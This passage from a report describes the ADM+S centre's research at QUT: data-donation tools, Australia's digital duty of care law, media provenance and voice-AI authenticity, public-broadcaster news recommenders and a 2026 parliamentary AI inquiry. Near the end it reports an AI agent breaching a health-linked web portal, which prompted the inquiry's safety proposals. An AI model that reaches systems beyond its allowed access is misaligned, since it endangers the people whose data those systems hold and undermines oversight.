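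The facility offers three routes for data donation. The *Australian Internet Observatory Project Plan* (Thomas, Angus and colleagues, 2024) made QUT staff responsible for two of them.

| Route | What the volunteer does | What researchers receive | University responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data download | Requests a personal file from the platform, then chooses what to upload | Activity history and advertising data | Queensland |
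| Browser extension | Installs it on a computer | Selected content from web pages | QUT |
| Phone app | Installs it on a phone | Selected content from the screen | QUT |

The first route relies on the EU's data protection regulation, which requires platforms to let users download their data. Most large platforms operate in the EU, and Australian researchers can use the same download feature.

Angus, who also chairs the centre's infrastructure committee, leads QUT's part. Obeid is technical lead for the whole facility and responsible for its system design. Patrik Wikström shares responsibility for the browser extensions. The plan gave QUT two more software developers.

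The main outside funder is the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC), which uses federal money to support shared research infrastructure and is separate from the ARC. Six universities also invest: RMIT (the lead), QUT, Queensland, Melbourne, Swinburne and Deakin. The project runs from June 2024 to May 2028. Its cost is unclear because the budget and payment schedule were removed from the published plan.

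The tools were due in stages, from the browser extension in September 2025 to the phone app in June 2026, so volunteers used an early version of MOAT at the 2025 election. According to the Australian Internet Observatory's *2026 Mid-Point Co-Design Overview* (2026), the central platform, where researchers set up projects and explore their data, was to open in August 2026.

### The digital duty of care

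In May 2026 the Australian Government set out its plans for a digital duty of care in an issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*. Platforms would have to prevent foreseeable harm, whereas older rules mostly dealt with harmful posts after they appeared.

ADM+S responded on 4 June with a policy brief, *Digital duty of care for online safety and platform accountability in Australia* (2026), written with the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics at the University of Melbourne. The brief names no individual authors. It mentions researchers from Melbourne, Sydney, QUT and Queensland who had taken part in the government's consultations, so QUT was involved, but its share of the writing is unclear.

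The brief sets out two models for the duty. Under a risk-based duty, a platform would have to check, for instance, whether its ad system was sending betting ads to problem gamblers, and take reasonable steps to stop it. An outcomes-based duty would require the platform to actively provide a safe, inclusive and healthy environment. The second is more ambitious, but a regulator would find it harder to show that a platform had failed to meet it. Under either model, the brief calls for the duty to cover discrimination and access to information as well as safety.

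They also propose a national platform observatory to track how algorithms target content at Australians and gather evidence to judge whether platforms are complying. Platforms' own transparency reports mostly give totals. A report that a company removed a million scam ads, for example, would not show how many scam ads reached pensioners.

The government released a draft bill on 8 September and took comments for two weeks. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, the draft included data access for approved researchers. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November after a deal with the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Platforms will have to let users turn off algorithms, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, gains new powers.

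The duty seems narrower than the centre wanted. Writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the law researcher Michael Davis noted that the draft protected adults from listed kinds of seriously harmful material but not from harmful design features. He saw little to suggest that it would cover risks to elections. Parliament later amended the bill, but if the duty stayed that narrow, it probably wouldn't cover the disguised political ads that MOAT recorded.

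The proposed observatory does not appear in So's account of the law. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) has a section on access schemes, which shows that data access was still in the bill when it reached the Senate. Access would help researchers, but they would still depend on the platforms' own records. An observatory could check those records against what volunteers saw. The Australian Internet Observatory could do some of this work, though its current project ends in May 2028, eighteen months after the vote.

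## Studying synthetic media and news recommendation

Some of the scam ads that volunteers' phones recorded during the 2025 election impersonated real people. Generative AI makes this easy, because a program can now copy a voice from a short recording. Generative Authenticity, another of the centre's signature projects, studies how people and institutions decide whether a voice, picture or video is what it appears to be.

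The web page for ADM+S's Generative Authenticity project lists four co-leaders: Burgess, Christopher Leckie of Melbourne, Anthony McCosker of Swinburne and Michael Richardson of New South Wales. Of the 32 people on the page, 12 are at QUT, more than at any other university. They include two of the four research fellows and three of the five doctoral students.

The researchers treat authenticity as partly a technical question and partly a cultural one. Software that sorts recordings into "real" and "AI-generated" can label them correctly and still mislead listeners about which to trust. For example, a politician's real speech can be cut so that a joke sounds like a threat, while someone who has lost the ability to speak may use a synthetic copy of their own voice without deceiving anyone. The researchers also study what happens after software classifies a recording, such as how a bank explains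 to a customer that its system mistook her voice for a fake.

### Signed records, watermarks and detectors

Authenticity infrastructure consists of technical systems meant to show where media came from or whether it is synthetic. The main kinds are signed records of a file's origin, watermarks and detectors.

The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When someone takes a picture with a compatible camera, the camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that would be different if anyone altered the file. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the device, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A newspaper can later check the signature against a public certificate and recompute the hash to see whether the file has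 changed. If an editor crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds a signed entry about the edit to the file's record.

That history is usually stored as metadata in the file, and a screenshot or an upload to social media often removes it. Most pictures never had a signed record, so a missing one proves little. Even a valid record shows only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, and a camera will sign a photograph of a fake displayed on a computer screen.

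Watermarks are part of the content itself. The company behind an image generator can adjust pixels in a pattern too faint to see, which its software can later detect. Audio watermarks similarly use changes too small to hear. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing may erase it. It also works only if whoever runs the generator applies it, and a scammer can download a model that doesn't add one. A forger who learned the pattern could add it to a genuine photograph to discredit the picture.

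Detectors need no cooperation from whoever made the file. They are models trained on real and synthetic media to estimate how likely a new file is to be synthetic. They rely on traces that generators left in the training examples, so they may miss the output of newer generators. Compression, such as on a phone line, can also hide the traces.

None of these methods can establish whether content is true. An article on Tech Policy Press, a technology policy site, contrasts an AI-made infographic that accurately displays verifiable data with an otherwise unaltered photograph that would be labelled "authentic" even though someone cropped it to mislead.

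### Who controls the provenance tools

According to ADM+S, the project investigated widely used provenance tools in 2025 and concluded that tools "that prioritise public interest over corporate control" were urgently needed. The annual report gives this conclusion in one sentence and does not name the tools investigated.

Signed records give power to whoever decides which certificates to trust, and to platforms, which decide whether users see the records at all. If platforms treated unsigned video as suspect, a woman filming police violence on an old phone would be at a disadvantage against a government press office with signed footage. A signed record could also endanger her if it revealed where she was standing. The project works with WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video.

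Developers of C2PA tools can reasonably reply that anyone may implement the open standard without paying a licence fee, and that creators can choose whether to attach a record and whether it names them. The standard is meant to show where a file came from and leave viewers to judge whether to believe it. Camera and software companies have to be involved because their products would do the signing. Developers can add that detectors have to keep up with every new generator, whereas a signature on a genuine photograph stays valid however good the fakes become.

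Anyone can read the C2PA specification, which answers part of the criticism, but that doesn't give them a say in which signers a major platform accepts. Public control would not fully resolve the criticism either. Another article on Tech Policy Press argues that a provenance system is only as credible as the institutions that validate it and the public's trust in them, so a certificate from a distrusted government would do little good. Independent oversight of the lists of trusted signers seems the most useful demand, and it would not require abandoning the standard.

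ADM+S reports that Phoebe Matich, a QUT research fellow, returned from a research trip funded by the project with the impression that C2PA was becoming more important for journalists' verification work. The project also plans to map "Authenticity-as-a-Service", its term for the business of selling verification to banks, platforms and publishers.

### Synthetic voices

By the end of 2025 the project was consolidating its work around Voice AI, systems that generate or imitate speech. Authenticity is hard to judge on a phone call because the listener has no picture to check and little time to think.

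*Voice AI and authenticity*, a working paper the centre published in August 2025, reviews the history of voice technologies, the research on them and some emerging responses, according to the abstract from ADM+S. Its authors include Craig McCosker of the ABC and Matich, Angus, Michelle Riedlinger and Aaron Snoswell of QUT.

The experimental work takes place in the Generative Authenticity Test Range, where researchers stage attacks and try out defences. In 2025 they demonstrated threats to online voice services, including customer assistance and emergency calls, and tested countermeasures. The project also tested new ways to detect fake audio. Much of the technical work probably depends on researchers in Melbourne, including Leckie and the research fellow Hanxun Huang.

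ADM+S does not give error rates for these tests in its annual report, but a detector's usefulness depends on them. If an emergency line received 10,000 calls, 100 of them synthetic, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both real and synthetic voices would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 real callers. About five in every six flagged calls would come from real people, some of them in danger. The same detector might be acceptable for a bank that could ask flagged callers for a password.

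Matich, Burgess and Richardson ran a pilot survey asking 61 people how they felt about AI voices in the media, according to Nickels (2026) in *New research reveals Australians’ concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI*. Attitudes were largely negative, and many participants described feeling "disappointed and cheated" when they realised that a voice was synthetic. They worried most about factual content, and less about fiction and lifestyle programs. Some doubted that a synthetic voice could carry emotion. One wrote that "if something is worth expressing, a human should express it", but made an exception for people who can't speak.

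The headline's reference to "Australians" is too broad for this evidence. Matich describes the pilot as small and unrepresentative. With 61 participants, each person counts for 1.6 per cent of the total, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Nickels gives no percentages for the attitudes, which is sensible with so few people.

Survey answers are also limited because participants can describe disappointment only with the AI voices they noticed, and they may have enjoyed others without knowing. An experiment could play people the same recording with and without an AI label to separate dislike of the sound from dislike of being deceived. The survey is a good source of questions for such research, and the distinction its participants drew between factual and other content would be worth testing first.

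### Choosing the news for ABC audiences

The ABC is also the centre's partner in *Evaluating Automated Cultural Curating and Ranking Systems with Synthetic Data*, a project on recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks items for each user. The project covers music and video as well as news.

A commercial recommender typically predicts how likely someone is to click on each story and puts the likeliest at the top. A public broadcaster also wants people to see stories that matter to them as citizens. A simple way to do this is to give each story two scores and combine them. Suppose a football report scores 0.9 for predicted interest and 0.1 for civic value, while a story about corruption at the local council scores 0.5 and 0.9. With 70 per cent of the weight on interest, the football report ranks first, by 0.66 to 0.62. With equal weights, the council story ranks first, by 0.70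 to 0.50, so whoever chooses the weights is making an editorial decision, even if that person is a software engineer.

In *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, Meese and Herbertson (2025) propose a large-scale method for producing civic scores, which rate the public value of news. The method builds on earlier attempts that used expert judgement or audience feedback. Meese and Herbertson both work at RMIT, so this research belongs to another of the Centre's nodes.

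Laura Gartry, a digital producer at the ABC and now a doctoral student on the project, wrote a fellowship paper on personalised news at Oxford's Reuters Institute. The paper (Gartry, 2024) covers ways to build public-interest values into rankings and recommends that newsrooms break down the barriers between departments. The Reuters Institute's *Personalised news*, which draws on interviews with publishers in five countries, describes the ABC's plan for "For You" panels that ask readers to log in. The centre's own recommenders are prototypes, which ABC staff and international experts tested at a workshop in mid-2025. ADM+S has not reported releasing them to the public.

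The project tests its recommenders largely on simulated users. A language model first writes a profile, perhaps of a retired nurse in Bendigo who follows health policy and skips sport. The recommender offers a list of stories, the model selects the ones she would read, and the recommender adjusts its next list. After many rounds with many profiles, researchers can see whether the recommender has narrowed the range of stories it offers. They can test a bad design this way without exposing real readers to it or needing anyone's private reading history.

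The invented nurse may behave like a stereotype of a nurse. Real people also read out of boredom, stop reading when a child wakes up, or lose interest in a subject they followed for years. The doctoral student Xinye Wanyan has built a tool that generates profiles with little supervision, and has written a paper on making simulated users behave more like real ones over time. Chenglong Ma, Jeffrey Chan and Danula Hettiachchi have worked on users with simulated personalities. These are useful improvements, but validation is as much of a problem here as it is for simulated search queries, because a recommender that does well with artificial readers still needs a trial with real ones.

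Another prototype aims to match recommendations to a reader's tolerance for cognitive load, or mental effort. It might offer a tired commuter a short explainer instead of a long investigation. This could bring people to subjects they would otherwise avoid, or it could steer some readers away from demanding journalism altogether. Counting clicks would not distinguish between these outcomes.

ADM+S lists Mark Andrejevic of Monash, Chan and Meese of RMIT and Kylie Pappalardo of QUT first among the researchers. RMIT appears to do most of the technical work on simulation. QUT focuses more on culture, law and values, including Pappalardo and Nicolas Suzor's research on unequal access to streaming. Burgess, Timothy Graham and Patrik Wikström are also on the team. The team has two industry projects with the music service Deezer.

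### What "diversity" means

Burgess was the lead author of a 2025 article in the *International Journal of Cultural Studies*. According to ADM+S, the article treats "diversity" as a keyword that several disciplines share when they discuss the politics of recommending culture. In cultural studies, a keyword is a term whose competing meanings reveal a disagreement about society. Diversity fits this definition because almost everyone who builds or regulates recommenders favours it, but they often mean different things by it.

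Computer scientists commonly define diversity as variety within a list. They score how different the two items in every pair are, then average the scores. If ten stories are each on a different topic, every pair scores 1, and so does the list. If all ten are about housing, the list scores 0.

Media policy specialists more often care whether people encounter a range of sources and viewpoints. They might prefer ten housing stories from ten outlets that disagree about rent control to ten stories on ten topics from one newspaper. The computer scientist's measure ranks the second list higher, so a system tuned to raise that measure could give people a narrower range of sources and viewpoints.

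The recommender project gives better representation of artists of colour on streaming services as an example of a value that a system might include. A playlist could cover ten genres and still contain only white musicians. It could also include one Aboriginal singer but place her tenth, where most listeners never reach her. Her inclusion would satisfy some measures of diversity but do almost nothing for her audience or income.

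A broadcaster also has to choose between diversity for each person and diversity across the public. If the ABC gave everybody the same ten balanced stories, each reader would see a good range, but the country as a whole would read only ten stories. If it gave every reader a different narrow list, the country would read a wide range of stories, but each person would see little variety. No single number can measure all of these aims, so a broadcaster has to say which it wants before engineers can test whether a recommender achieves it.

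### Alignment and safety

In October 2025, Snoswell and Burgess won a $109,933 grant for a project on "balancing editorial and audience values in AI alignment" (ADM+S, 2025). In AI research, alignment usually means making a system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Snoswell and Burgess aim to build AI tools that keep personalised news consistent with editorial standards. The Queensland and Bavarian governments fund the grant program, and the project's partners are the Technical University of Munich, the ABC and the Bavarian broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk.

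This use of the term is narrower than the one common in debates about advanced AI, but in both cases the system needs a target and the people it serves don't agree on one. An editor may want everyone to see a report on flood preparation, while many readers would choose the cricket. A single reader's preferences may also conflict. Someone who clicks on every murder story may say, if asked, that he wants less crime news. A recommender that matched his clicks perfectly would be aligned with his behaviour but not with his stated values.

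The centre's annual report for 2025 does not mention any results from this grant, which was barely two months old when the year ended.

"Safety" has a similar range of meanings. The Generative Authenticity team planned to interview people who work in responsible AI and in "trust and safety", the platform departments that deal with abuse and harmful content, about how they handle the tension between safety in the public interest and "commercial safety", which prioritises risks to the company. For instance, a voice-cloning company might block imitations of film stars, who can afford to sue, and its lawyers could consider the product safe even if the company did little to stop scammers from imitating people's grandchildren to steal pensioners' savings.

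The annual report includes the question but no findings, because the interviews were due in 2026. The distinction between the two kinds of safety is still useful, though they often coincide. For example, a company that fears lawsuits over scams has a commercial reason to protect pensioners, and regulation is partly meant to create such reasons.

### The parliamentary inquiry into AI

Federal politicians were using "safety" in a broader sense by late 2026. Both houses of parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, as Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Clayton Utz explain in *From patchwork to playbook*. The centre made a submission and lists its 14 authors on the ADM+S website. The first is Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at Sydney. The four from QUT are Burgess, Angus, Henry Fraser and the doctoral student Ned Watt. Seven of the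 14 also signed the centre's submission on the draft digital duty of care bill.

Eight of the group's 14 members had contributed to the *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024) for an earlier inquiry.

The new committee sent early advice to the prime minister on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The immediate cause was an OpenAI agent's breach in June of a web portal linked to the health system, which the public did not learn about until September. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after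 AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's letter.

The final report followed in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* highlights proposals for an AI safety regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, payment for creators whose work is used to train AI models, and earlier consultation with staff before employers introduce AI. The proposals on creators' pay are the most closely related to the centre's work on media.

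Neither Xinhua nor Dynamic Business mentions the centre, so their reports are not evidence that its submission changed anything. Its influence would be hard to establish because unions, companies and other researchers also gave evidence. According to ADM+S, an earlier parliamentary report on AI in public bodies, which cited a different submission by the centre, had already recommended a permanent committee.

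None of the November recommendations is law yet. The prime minister had announced mandatory AI safety and security protections on 10 November, so that part may move quickly, but the rest could take longer. The Australian Government responded to the earlier Senate inquiry on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the inquiry's final report. A similar delay would put its response to the November recommendations in early 2028, after the centre's seven-year term has ended.
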